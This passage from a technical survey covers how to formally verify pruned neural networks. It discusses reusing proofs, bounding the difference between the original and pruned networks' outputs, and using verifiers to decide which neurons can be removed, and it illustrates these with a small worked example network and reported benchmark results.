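These shares match counts of 17, 4, 5, 4 and 6 out of 36. They cannot come from a total of 32 problems, and the paper does not explain the difference. Whichever total is correct, nearly half the proofs remained mostly intact and about one in six was almost useless. Li and Li suggest that pruning may have removed crucial edges in the latter cases.

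MUC-G4 was 9.2 times as fast as the baseline on average, and it solved 19.0% of the cases that had previously returned unknown. It was faster in most cases, but in three it was much slower because the old cores could not guide the new search. The average excludes problems on which both methods timed out, so it describes the easier part of the benchmark. Li and Li also give no separate figure for the time spent extracting and shrinking the cores, though that time adds to the total for an engineer who has to verify both networks.

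Li and Li measured the speedup using an ordinary linear programming solver so that the search strategies of existing verifiers would not affect the comparison. They acknowledge that overall performance may be unsatisfactory as a result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MUC-G4 is faster than a leading verifier that starts from scratch on the pruned network. The largest of the eight networks has 200 hidden neurons. Li and Li present their encoding as covering node pruning, but they tested only edge pruning.

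The paper also reports a 14.1-times speedup for quantization. On quantized versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, all the cores remained valid in 17.4% of cases, at least 95% but not all of them in 76.8%, and at least 90% in the rest. Li and Li conclude that quantization preserves the neurons' phases better than pruning does. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks and properties, so they don't isolate the effect of the compression method.

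### Reusing the tree

IVAN (2023) keeps the whole branching tree from the original network's proof, whereas MUC-G4 keeps cores. The tree also fits a pruned network stored with explicit zeros. The verifier starts at the tree's leaves and checks each one on the updated network. If it cannot prove the property at a leaf, it branches further from there.

IVAN also edits the tree. It scores each branching decision by how much the lower bound on the property's margin rose on each of the two branches, taking the smaller increase. If that increase is below a threshold, IVAN removes the decision and keeps only one of its two subtrees. The result is still a complete tree of phase choices, so its leaves cover all inputs. When IVAN has to branch again, it favours the decisions that worked well before. In the paper's worked example, verification takes nine bound computations from scratch, five starting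 from the old leaves, and three starting from the edited tree.

On quantized networks, IVAN's geometric mean speedup over its baseline was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu. The largest speedup was 43 times, on a problem where editing reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy problems took slightly longer because IVAN had to store the tree. Ugare and colleagues also tried a standard way to reuse earlier work, giving the mixed-integer solver Gurobi a starting solution from the original problem, but it hardly helped.

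None of these tests involved pruning. The closest is a stress test in which Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a fresh search on all five networks. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of them because the old tree no longer suited the new network. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% changes alter a network more overall than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning does, which would make pruning an easy case. Li and Li's results, where some proofs lost over 80% of their cores after 20% of the edges were removed, suggest otherwise, at least for small networks.

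Ugare and colleagues also prove a guarantee for changes to the output layer. The old tree is certain to work, without further branching, if the size of the weight change is at most

$$\delta = \frac{|m|}{\lVert C \rVert\,\eta}$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the relaxed bounds prove the property, $C$ is the vector of coefficients that defines the property, and $\eta$ is the greatest length of the vector of last-hidden-layer outputs. For $y \le 1.6$ on the small network, $m$ is 0.1, $\lVert C \rVert$ is 1 and $\eta$ is about 2.06, so the guarantee covers changes up to about 0.049. Removing an edge into the output changes a weight by 1, roughly 20 times as much. Rounding can stay within a limit like this, but pruning does so only if the removed weights are very small or the margin is large.

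### Proof templates

Older work reuses regions of hidden-layer values instead of phases. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced proof templates, which can be reused between proofs on the same network. A template is a set of values for the neurons of one hidden layer, usually a range for each neuron, that the remaining layers provably map to safe outputs. To verify a new input region, the verifier computes bounds only as far as that layer. If the bounds fall inside the template, the proof is complete.

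*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, which extends templates to compressed versions of a network. In the small network, the ranges $0 \le h_1 \le 1.6$ and $0 \le h_2 \le 1.5$ form a template for $y \le 1.6$, since $h_1 - h_2$ cannot exceed 1.6 within them. If both inputs lie between 0 and 0.8, then $h_1$ is at most 1.6 and $h_2$ at most 1.3, so the template proves the property for that region. Removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ leaves the output layer unchanged, so the template remains valid. The new range of $h_2$, from 0 to 0.5, also fits inside the template, so the property still holds on that region. The template does not cover the full unit square, where $h_1$ reaches 2.

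In general, pruning may affect the layers on both sides of the template. FANC first widens each template slightly around the compressed network's values for the given image, then checks that the widened template still leads to safe outputs. If an input region does not fit into any valid template, FANC finishes the ordinary verification. It therefore proves at least as much as DeepZ, the fast but incomplete verifier it builds on. Unlike MUC-G4 and IVAN, it cannot return a counterexample.

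Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on pruned versions of four classifiers, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They removed the smallest weights from the fully connected layers in steps of 10% and did not prune the convolutional layers. The property to be verified was that changing any 2 × 2 patch of pixels does not change the predicted class. The table gives the speed relative to DeepZ without templates, so a value below 1 means that FANC was slower.

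| Weights removed | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.72 | 1.49 | 1.83 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 2.77 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.44 |
| 60% | 2.78 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.31 |

The median speedup was 1.48. Counting the time to create the templates, FANC was between 1.36 and 1.73 times as fast over the whole series of networks. The benefit can disappear suddenly, as it does between 60% and 70% pruning on the fully connected MNIST network. Ugare and colleagues propose a quick way to predict this by running both networks on sample images and comparing the outputs of each layer. On the fully connected MNIST network, the largest relative difference rose from 0.10 to 0.16 as the speedup vanished. But the convolutional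 MNIST network still had a speedup of 1.48 at 70% pruning, where its difference was also 0.16. The measure can therefore help compare pruned versions of one network, but no single threshold works for every network.

FANC depends on many similar verification queries about one image. For example, a 2 × 2 patch can occupy 729 positions in an MNIST image, and a few templates can be reused across all of them. For ordinary local robustness, where every pixel can change a little at once, making the templates takes more time than they save. MUC-G4 and IVAN can help with a single query of that kind.

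In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) use unpruned networks to examine when templates help at all. If a network has $L$ layers that each take the same amount of work, the template is at layer $k$, and a share $\rho$ of the questions fits into it, then the template saves a fraction $\rho\,(L-k)/L$ of the work, minus the work of making and matching templates. Even if every question fits and making and matching templates takes no time, a template at the second of seven layers cannot make verification more than 3.5 times as fast. A later layer usually gives a better fit but leaves less work to skip.

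Whether a template fits depends on which neurons are unstable. A template that covers several questions must include every neuron that is unstable in any of them, and each added neuron loosens its bounds. If each question makes different neurons unstable, a template that covers them all is probably too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that templates fitted more often on networks trained for provable robustness than on networks with standard training. FANC's pruning results come from robustly trained networks, so an engineer may see worse results with an ordinary one.

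With templates at fixed layers, as in earlier work, verification ranged from 1.91 times as fast as without templates to 14% slower. FastCert, a tool by Das and colleagues, first runs a small sample of verification questions, then uses the results to select the layers or turn templates off. On average, it is 1.13 times as fast as the fixed-layer method.

### Conflicts that need no recheck

MUC-G4, IVAN and FANC all recheck the old proof's parts on the new network, so a part that no longer holds wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse learned conflicts without rechecking them, which is safe only if both queries concern the same network and the new query allows no inputs or unsafe outputs that the old one did not. Any combination of phases that was impossible in the old query is then also impossible in the new one.

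A pruned network does not meet this condition. On the original small network, "$h_2$ inactive" is a valid conflict for $y > 1.6$. If the solver reused this conflict on the network without the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$, it would skip the branch that contains (1, 1) and report UNSAT even though the property is false.

Where the condition holds, the gains are moderate. In a search for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which an MNIST classifier is robust, reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and increased the number of images solved from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The solver tries larger and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ in turn, and it can reuse a conflict only at a smaller value than the one where it found the conflict. On 491 questions about a neural network that certifies a spacecraft docking controller, the verifier split difficult input regions into parts and reused the conflicts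 from the whole region for each part. Reuse made the verifier 1.92 times as fast.

A solver could combine the two approaches on a pruned network. A core that passes MUC-G4's recheck is a proved conflict for the pruned network, so Elsaleh and colleagues' condition allows the solver to reuse it without another check for a smaller $\varepsilon$ or for part of the input region.

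## What a result about one network says about the other

A proof or counterexample for either network, original or pruned, does not automatically carry over to the other. In the small network, removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ made the true property $y \le 1.6$ false, and removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ made the false property $y \le 1.4$ true.

A counterexample for one network takes little compute to test on the other, which only has to be run on that input to see whether it fails too. To transfer a proof, Li and Li recheck its steps on the pruned network. Another way is to prove a limit on how far apart the two networks' outputs can be.

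### The margin rule

Let $f$ be the original network and $f'$ the pruned one, each with a single output, and let the property be that the output never exceeds $c$. Suppose that $|f'(x) - f(x)| \le \delta$ for every input in the region, and that the original's output never exceeds $c - \delta$. Then

$$f'(x) \;\le\; f(x) + \delta \;\le\; (c - \delta) + \delta \;=\; c$$

so the pruned network has the property too. The difference condition treats the two networks alike, so the rule also works in reverse: if the pruned network has a margin of at least $\delta$, the original meets the bound. Large violations carry over as well. If $f(x) > c + \delta$ at some input, then $f'(x) > c$ there.

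In the small network, the margin for $y \le 1.6$ is 0.1. Cutting both edges into $h_2$ fixes that neuron's output at 0.5, which changes $y$ by $h_2 - 0.5$, where $h_2$ is the original value. Since $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.5, the change lies between −0.5 and 1. The smallest valid $\delta$ is therefore 1, ten times the margin, so the rule can't prove that the pruned network satisfies the property. The property still holds, because the pruned network's output never exceeds 1.5. The largest increase occurs at (1, 0), where the original output is −0.5. At (1, 1), where the original output is closest to the limit, the two networks have the same output.

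The rule is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Removing only the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ also gives $\delta = 1$, and in that case the property fails. When $\delta$ is larger than the margin, the engineer cannot tell from these two numbers whether the property holds and has to verify the pruned network itself.

For an upper limit, only increases in the output matter. Removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ changes $y$ by $-x_1$, which is never positive, so $y \le 1.6$ also holds for the pruned network without any margin, even though $\delta$ is again 1.

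For a classifier, the margin is the lead of the predicted class's score over each other score. If every score can change by up to $\delta$, a lead can shrink by up to $2\delta$, because one score may fall while the other rises. A lead of more than $2\delta$ throughout the region therefore guarantees that the predicted class stays the same. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) transfer robustness results from a pruned network to the original. They do so to save space on Ising machines, specialized hardware that searches over a limited number of two-valued variables.

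### Two copies with one input

Running both networks on test data gives only a lower bound on $\delta$, since some untested input may produce a larger difference. To prove an upper bound, the engineer can put both networks into one formula and ask for an input on which they differ by more than $\delta$:

$$P(x) \;\land\; y = f(x) \;\land\; y' = f'(x) \;\land\; (y' - y > \delta \;\lor\; y - y' > \delta)$$

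The first copy uses the original network's equations. The second uses the pruned network's equations, with the indicators and any fine-tuned weights and biases, and has its own variables for the hidden neurons and the output. An UNSAT result proves that the outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. If the networks have several outputs, the last part of the formula needs a pair of inequalities for each output.

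Both copies must receive the same input $x$. If they had separate inputs, the solver could give (1, 1) to one and (1, 0) to the other, and two identical copies of the small network would appear to differ by 2. Hadad and colleagues use the same construction, which they call a siamese encoding, to check that a circuit stays within a specified distance of the full network.

The second copy can double the number of ReLU choices, but the two copies can share variables for neurons that pruning doesn't affect. In the small network, cutting the edges into $h_2$ doesn't change $h_1$, so the formula needs only one set of variables for $h_1$.

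Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, tested a two-copy encoding with the general-purpose solver Z3. Z3 proved identical copies equivalent in every test, taking less than 27 minutes for the largest network, which had 5.6 million parameters. They then changed randomly chosen parameters in one copy of a digit classifier with one hidden layer of ten neurons and 7,960 parameters in total. With one change, Z3 proved two loose limits on the output difference in 30 seconds each, but timed out on whether the two copies always predicted the same class. With two changes, it reached the ten-minute limit on all three questions. Pruning 20% of that network's weights would change about 1,600 of them.

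The two-copy formula is also larger than the formula for the pruned network alone, so it is a poor way to check a single known property. It is more useful for many properties because one proof of $\delta$ transfers every bound that has enough margin. It also helps when nobody has written the requirements down. Teuber and colleagues point out that it is easier to state that a network should stay close to a trusted reference network than to specify what it should do.

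### Tracking the difference through the layers

Most fast verifiers bound neurons with intervals or linear relaxations, and they handle the two-copy formula badly. Even for two identical copies of the small network, interval arithmetic allows the outputs to differ by up to 3.5.

*ReluDiff* describes a test on larger networks in which two identical networks are joined into one that outputs their difference. ReluVal, an interval-based verifier, timed out after several hours without proving that the difference was small, and DeepPoly, which uses linear relaxations, could not prove it. The ReluDiff tool, which tracks the differences between matching neurons, needed less than a second. The paper calls this approach differential verification.

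For a pruned network whose other weights and biases are unchanged, the difference between two matching sums is

$$z_j - z'_j = \sum_i w_{i,j}\,(h_i - h'_i) \;+\; \sum_i r_{i,j}\, w_{i,j}\, h'_i$$

The first sum passes on the differences from the previous layer. The second adds the contributions of the edges that pruning removed from this layer. If pruning removed nothing, the differences are 0 at every layer, however wide the neurons' ranges are.

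The ReLU never increases a difference. If both neurons are active on every input, the difference is unchanged, and if both are inactive, it becomes 0. If one is always inactive, the difference is the other's output, with a minus sign if the inactive neuron belongs to the original. A verifier has to approximate when both neurons are unstable, or when one is unstable and the other is always active. In the small network with both edges into $h_2$ cut, the sums inside $h_2$ differ by $x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. The difference after the ReLU is therefore at most 1 too, which proves $\delta = 1$ without any branching.

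ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 bounds on the difference between two networks, while the other two tools each proved at most 413. But the second network in each pair was a copy of the first with its weights shortened from 32 to 16 bits. Pruning usually changes weights far more, so these results do not show how well the method works on pruned networks.

VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues' tool, represents the neurons and their differences with zonotopes. A zonotope writes each quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share unknowns, so the zonotopes preserve the relationship between them until a ReLU has to be approximated. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with identical networks in which the separate zonotopes accumulate error, while the zonotope for the difference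 stays at exactly 0. If the bounds are too loose, VeryDiff splits the input region and repeats the analysis on each part. It does not branch on ReLU phases, and Teuber and colleagues do not guarantee that it will reach an answer.

### Equal outputs, close outputs and the same class

"Equivalent" can mean three different things for a pair of networks, and each lets different properties carry over.

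If the two networks give equal outputs on every input in the region, they have the same properties there. Pruning achieves this in special cases, such as deleting a neuron that always outputs 0 or folding a constant neuron into the next layer's biases. *Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Romanello and Piazza, 2024) proposes a pruning method that preserves the outputs exactly and needs neither data nor fine-tuning. The method is based on lumpability, a condition for merging states of a Markov chain, which models random movement between states. Ordinary magnitude pruning removes weights that do affect the output, so the pruned network's outputs normally differ from the original's.

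If the difference between two networks' outputs is bounded, the margin rule can be used to transfer numerical limits from one network to the other. The bounds add up over repeated pruning. If each of three rounds changes the output by at most 0.1, the final network's output may differ from the first's by as much as 0.3.

If two networks always predict the same class, local robustness proved for one also holds for the other, with no margin needed. Limits on the scores may not hold for the other, because the scores can differ greatly while the class stays the same, as when every score is doubled. In the collision avoidance example, both networks would advise the same manoeuvre, but a score that stays below 1,500 in one could exceed that limit in the other. Close scores do not guarantee the same class either. If scores of 5.0 and 4.9 become 4.9 and 5.0, the decision reverses although each score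 changes by only 0.1.

Teuber and colleagues prove that checking class agreement is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, just like checking a bounded difference. In practice, differential verification helps much more with bounded differences than with class agreement. On digit classifiers with 5% of their neurons pruned, tracking the difference raised the number of proved difference bounds from 23 to 352. For class agreement, it lowered the number of proofs from 895 to 885 because the extra computation brought no benefit.

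The reason follows from the margin rule. On an input near the boundary between two classes, the original's winning score may lead by almost nothing. If a lead can shrink by $2\delta$, a bound on the difference says nothing about such an input. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. Classifiers usually turn scores into confidences with the softmax function, and if the winning class has confidence $p$, its score leads every other score by at least

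$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the original network gives a class at least 90% softmax confidence, that class's score is higher than every other score by at least about 2.2. If pruning changes no score by more than 1, this lead shrinks by at most 2, so the pruned network predicts the same class on every such input.

The table shows results on pruned networks, with α,β-CROWN applied to the two-copy version of each question.

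| Networks | Neurons pruned | Property | Questions | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5–30% | Outputs within 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | 5% | Outputs within 1 | 701 | 352 | 175 |
| Particle jets | 10–50%, then retrained | Same class if confident | 1,600 | 77 | 18 |

Both tools ran on a single processor thread, which put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it normally uses graphics processors. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples. The comparison therefore supports using differential methods to prove closeness, but not for every part of the task.

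Many of the unproved claims were false. VeryDiff found counterexamples to 153 of the 306 collision avoidance claims, even though Teuber and colleagues had already left out those that failed at the centre of the input region. Of the 1,600 claims about the particle jet networks, which classify collision debris for the Large Hadron Collider, 1,427 had counterexamples. Pruning had halved the accuracy of some of these networks, so they were likely to disagree with the originals.

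A pruned network can keep its accuracy and still be hard to prove close to the original. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit classifiers and retrained them, and accuracy fell by at most 0.09 percentage points. Of 3,200 claims that the two networks' outputs stayed within 1 of each other, VeryDiff proved 484, refuted 310, and left the rest undecided after two minutes each. In other tests, its advantage shrank as the two networks' weights differed more and as the networks became deeper.

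An engineer may accept a compressed network whose outputs are close to the original's on most inputs, rather than all. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that the two networks' outputs differ by at most a set amount on at least a chosen share of the input region. The paper argues that a worst-case check cannot distinguish a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. Its method tracks the difference between the networks, with zeros in place of pruned neurons, and uses the variance of the inputs to tighten the probability bound.

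A guarantee of this kind transfers a property only to the inputs it covers, and the property may hold on many more. After the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ is removed, the small network's output is within 0.1 of its original value on 22.5% of the unit square. The margin therefore guarantees $y \le 1.6$ only there, but the pruned network satisfies the bound on 92% of the square. The certificate also doesn't identify the inputs where the networks differ, which may be the ones that matter in a safety application.

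### From a smaller network back to the original

Smaller networks are often easier to verify, but proving a property of a network after ordinary pruning does not prove it for the original. For example, deleting $h_2$ from the small network leaves $y = x_1 + x_2$, for which a solver can prove $y \ge 0$, but the original outputs −0.5 at (1, 0).

A sound reduction avoids the error by keeping a record of what the removed neurons could have contributed. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, look for neurons in a layer whose outputs stay close to a common value throughout the input region. They remove these neurons and add their possible contributions to the next layer's biases, which become intervals. If $B$ is the set of removed neurons and neuron $i$ outputs a value between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the new bias of neuron $j$ is

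$$\hat{b}_j = b_j + \sum_{i \in B} w_{i,j}\,[l_i, u_i]$$

For each input, the reduced network produces a range of outputs that contains the original network's output. If none of these ranges contains an unsafe output, the original network is safe too.

In the small network, interval arithmetic puts $h_2$ between 0 and 1.5. A sound reduction replaces $h_2$ with $\beta$, which may be any number in that range, so $y = h_1 - \beta$. In an SMT formula, $\beta$ is one more real variable with two bounds, so the arithmetic stays linear. The reduced network's output lies between −1.5 and 2. This range correctly leaves open whether the original network's output can go below 0, and it proves that the original satisfies $y \le 2.1$. It does not prove $y \le 1.6$, because the reduction has lost the link between $h_1$ and $h_2$. A SAT answer on the reduced network may therefore be a false alarm.

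Ladner and Althoff adjust the tolerance for merging automatically to make the network as small as possible while the proof still succeeds. The intervals depend on the input region, so a different region usually needs a new reduction. They report reducing networks to a fraction of their neurons, with a similar drop in verification time. By their account, an earlier method that merged neurons based on their behaviour on a dataset had to keep 80–90% of the neurons to provide formal error bounds.

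The reduced network helps with verification but can't replace the original on the drone, because its biases are intervals rather than single numbers. However, a proof about it can also cover a deployed pruned network. If every interval for a removed neuron includes 0, the reduced network's output ranges also contain the outputs of the network with those neurons deleted. In the example, the proof of $y \le 2.1$ holds for both the original network and the network without $h_2$. If an interval does not include 0, the engineer can widen it until it does, though this loosens the result.

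### Testing the pruned network's counterexamples on the original

Ordinary pruning can still help find violations in the original network. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, give a mixed-integer solver the pruned network and run the original on each solution the solver finds. The search stops if the solution is also a counterexample for the original, and otherwise continues.

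Suppose the property is $y \le 1.4$, which the original small network violates, and the solver searches the version without the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$. It might first find (1, 0.5), where the pruned network outputs 1.5. The original outputs 0.5 there, so the solver has to keep searching. At (1, 1) the pruned network outputs 2 and the original outputs 1.5, so both violate the property. But if the solver had searched the version without the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$, it would have found no violation, because that network satisfies the property. An unsuccessful search of a pruned network is therefore no evidence that the original is safe.

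Pham and colleagues tried this on 160 robustness questions about classifiers of digit and clothing images, with two or four hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Each run had a 300-second limit. The table shows the share of questions on which the pruned network led to a counterexample faster than a direct search on the original, excluding fine-tuning time.

| Pruning by magnitude | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
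|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no fine-tuning | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Weights, fine-tuned | 65.6% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| Neurons, no fine-tuning | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Neurons, fine-tuned | 59.4% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 46.3% |

Some of the pruned networks without fine-tuning classified images little better than random guessing but still led to counterexamples. A pruned network only has to produce promising inputs, because each one is then checked on the original network. Searching the original network directly was generally faster than using a fine-tuned pruned network, once the time for fine-tuning was included. Fine-tuning after neuron pruning also made the inputs worse candidates. Pham and colleagues think it moved the pruned network too far from the original for the two to share many counterexamples.

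At the highest pruning rate, the search found some counterexamples much sooner but timed out on more questions. On the digit classifiers, a search with light pruning timed out less often than a direct search. An engineer could therefore run a short search on a heavily pruned copy first, and start a full verification of the original only if that search finds nothing.

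## Using proofs to decide what can be removed

In the methods described so far, a heuristic such as weight magnitude determines what to prune, and the verifier checks the result afterwards, as in Li and Li's experiments. If the check fails, the engineer has a counterexample but doesn't know which removal to undo. The engineer can instead use the verifier to prove that each removal meets a requirement before making it. This takes many more queries and usually removes less. The requirement may be to leave every output unchanged, keep the outputs within a tolerance, or preserve only the predicted class. Weaker requirements allow more pruning, but fewer of the original network's properties carry over.

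### Neurons that always output zero

Deleting a hidden neuron that outputs 0 on every input doesn't change the network's outputs, so the smaller network has all the properties of the original. To find such neurons, Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, first run the network on random inputs and rule out every neuron that outputs anything but 0. For each remaining candidate, they use a verifier to check whether any input can make its output nonzero. If the verifier returns UNSAT, they delete the neuron and its edges, along with any earlier neuron left with no outgoing edges.

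Each query needs only the layers before the candidate, because later layers cannot affect its output. For a candidate in the second hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, the formula contains 50 other ReLU neurons instead of 299.

In the paper's example, a neuron computes $v_2 - v_3$, where $v_2$ and $v_3$ are equal on every input. All the weights have the same absolute value, so magnitude pruning does not single out this neuron, but a verifier can prove that the neuron always outputs 0.

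Gokulanathan and colleagues ran 20,000 random inputs through each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and considered removing the 1,069 hidden neurons that none of these inputs activated. The verifier, Marabou, proved that 535 of them could be removed, about 4% of all hidden neurons. For 15 others, it found an input that activated the neuron. The remaining 519 queries reached the four-hour limit, so those neurons stayed. The timeouts alone took over 2,000 hours of computation, though the queries can run in parallel. Most networks lost between 11 and 15 of their 300 hidden neurons, and one lost 29.

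These proofs are slightly weaker than the method requires. Marabou could not express "not equal to 0", so the query tested whether the neuron's output could reach 0.01. An UNSAT answer proves only that the output stays below 0.01, so deleting the neuron might still change the network's output slightly. Other thresholds led to almost the same removals, which suggests that most of these neurons always output 0. An SMT solver for linear real arithmetic avoids the problem because it accepts the strict inequality $z > 0$.

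### Neurons that are always linear

The small network has no neuron that always outputs 0. But the ReLU in $h_1$ has no effect, because $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative on the unit square. The output is therefore $y = x_1 + x_2 - h_2$, and $h_1$ can be removed.

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, call a neuron phase-redundant if it has the same phase on every input, which is what "stable" means for a ReLU. If the phase is inactive, they delete the neuron. If it is active, the neuron just computes a weighted sum, $v = b_v + \sum_i c_i x_i$, and the next layer can absorb it. A neuron $u$ that receives $v$ with weight $c$ becomes

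$$u = (b_u + c\,b_v) + \sum_i c\,c_i\,x_i + \text{(its other terms)}$$

The outputs stay exactly the same, but the new links skip a layer, and there may be many. In the middle of an ACAS Xu network, absorbing one neuron removes 100 links and can create 2,500. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) avoids these links by merging a layer's always-active neurons into a smaller set. According to *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), $K + 1$ neurons are enough if the merged neurons feed $K$ outputs and their inputs are never negative. The merge therefore saves neurons only if the layer has more than $K + 1$ always-active neurons.

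The same paper gives a solver-free test for always-active neurons. If a neuron's inputs, weights and bias are all zero or positive, its sum cannot be negative. The neuron $h_1$ passes this test.

Classifying the other neurons requires an optimization problem or a verification query, and solving two problems per neuron, one for each end of its range, is slow. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) classifies all the neurons with one mixed-integer program. The method keeps a list of phases that no input has yet produced, such as "neuron 7 active", and the program searches for an input that produces as many of them as possible. Those phases then come off the list. Once the solver proves that no input produces any of the remaining phases, the neurons they belong to must be stable. On CIFAR-10 networks, the median speedup over the previous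 method was a factor of 183.

How much this removes depends on how the network was trained. Serra and colleagues could remove, with no loss of accuracy, about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large MNIST classifiers trained with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which discourages large weights. Without the penalty, they could remove almost nothing.

They also checked whether magnitude pruning would have removed the same connections. At the same pruning rate, it would have kept 18% of the connections of always-inactive neurons, which are harmless to remove. It would have removed some of these only after pruning 99% of the network's connections.

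### Trusting samples instead of proofs

It takes less computation to treat a neuron as stable if its phase never changes on sample data. Serra and colleagues tried this with the training set, and about 32% of the neurons in their MNIST classifiers qualified. Only about 1% of those were unstable on the test set. But the test set consists of more images of the same kind, and a safety property has to hold on unusual inputs too.

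Some compression methods carry this risk. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (Dobler and Lemmerich, 2025) merges neurons that are active on almost all inputs. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) stabilizes neurons using activation statistics from sampled data.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* shows that treating a neuron with sum $z$ and outgoing weight $o$ as always active changes the sum it feeds into by $-o\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. In the small network, $h_2$ is active on 87.5% of the unit square, so there is about a 26% chance that it is active on all of ten random inputs. Wrongly treating it as always active raises the output at (0, 1) from 1 to 1.5.

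### Changes that cancel out before the output

An unstable neuron can also be removable without any effect on the output. Suppose that $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and that

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 1), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 2), \quad y = q - p$$

The neuron $a$ is active for some inputs and inactive for others. Replacing it with 0 changes $p$ and $q$, but by the same amount, so $y$ is still 1. Lahav and Katz call a neuron $k$-forward-redundant if replacing it with a linear function affects only the next $k$ layers. They count sums and ReLUs as separate layers, so $a$ is 2-forward-redundant. (Their formal definition counts one layer more than their own example does.)

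To test for this, they duplicate the part of the network from the neuron onwards, replace the neuron in one copy, and use the verifier to search for an input that makes the two copies differ at the chosen layer. If that layer is the output layer, an UNSAT result proves that the removal preserves the network's function exactly.

Neurons that are each safe to remove alone can be unsafe to remove together. Suppose that neurons $a$ and $b$ both output at least 1 on every input and feed only the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. That neuron outputs 0, and still does if either $a$ or $b$ is removed, but it outputs 1 if both are. The verifier therefore has to check each removal on the network left by the earlier ones, or check the whole group at once. Phase-redundant neurons are an exception, because replacing them changes no other value in the network.

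### Bounded changes and unchanged classes

Lahav and Katz define two further classes of neuron whose removal does change the output. A neuron is relaxed-redundant if a straight line can replace its ReLU with an error below a chosen threshold. For a sum between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the line with the smallest maximum error is

$$\ell(z) = \frac{u}{u-l}\,z - \frac{l\,u}{2(u-l)}, \qquad \text{with error } \frac{-l\,u}{2(u-l)}$$

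This line is parallel to the upper side of the triangle relaxation and lies halfway between that side and the bend of the ReLU. The error is small if either bound is close to zero.

For $h_2$, with bounds −0.5 and 1.5, the line is $0.75z_2 + 0.1875$ and the error is at most 0.1875. The small network then has no ReLU that matters and reduces to

$$y = 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 - 0.5625$$

The original network satisfies $y \le 1.6$ with a margin of only 0.1, so the error bound alone doesn't prove that the property still holds after the replacement. Checking the new network directly does prove it, because the maximum of $y$ is now 1.4375. Ladner and Althoff also replace neurons approximately, but they keep the error in the network as an interval, whereas this replacement gives an ordinary network that an engineer can deploy.

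When several neurons are replaced, their errors add up. The line's slope is less than 1, so a replaced neuron doesn't amplify the error from earlier layers, but it adds its own. The weights between layers can still amplify the total. Lahav and Katz's results on the ACAS Xu networks show how quickly the errors accumulate. Each row of the table includes the always-inactive neurons, and the last three also include the always-active ones.

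| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Bound on output change |
|---|---|---|
| Always inactive | 4% | 0 |
| Always active as well | 4.2% | 0 |
| Error up to 0.0001 as well | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| Error up to 0.001 as well | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| Error up to 0.01 as well | 4.9% | 525.1 |

The loosest threshold removes less than an additional 1% of the neurons, and the resulting bound is too large to be useful. Lahav and Katz say their output bounds are far from tight, so the real changes may be much smaller.

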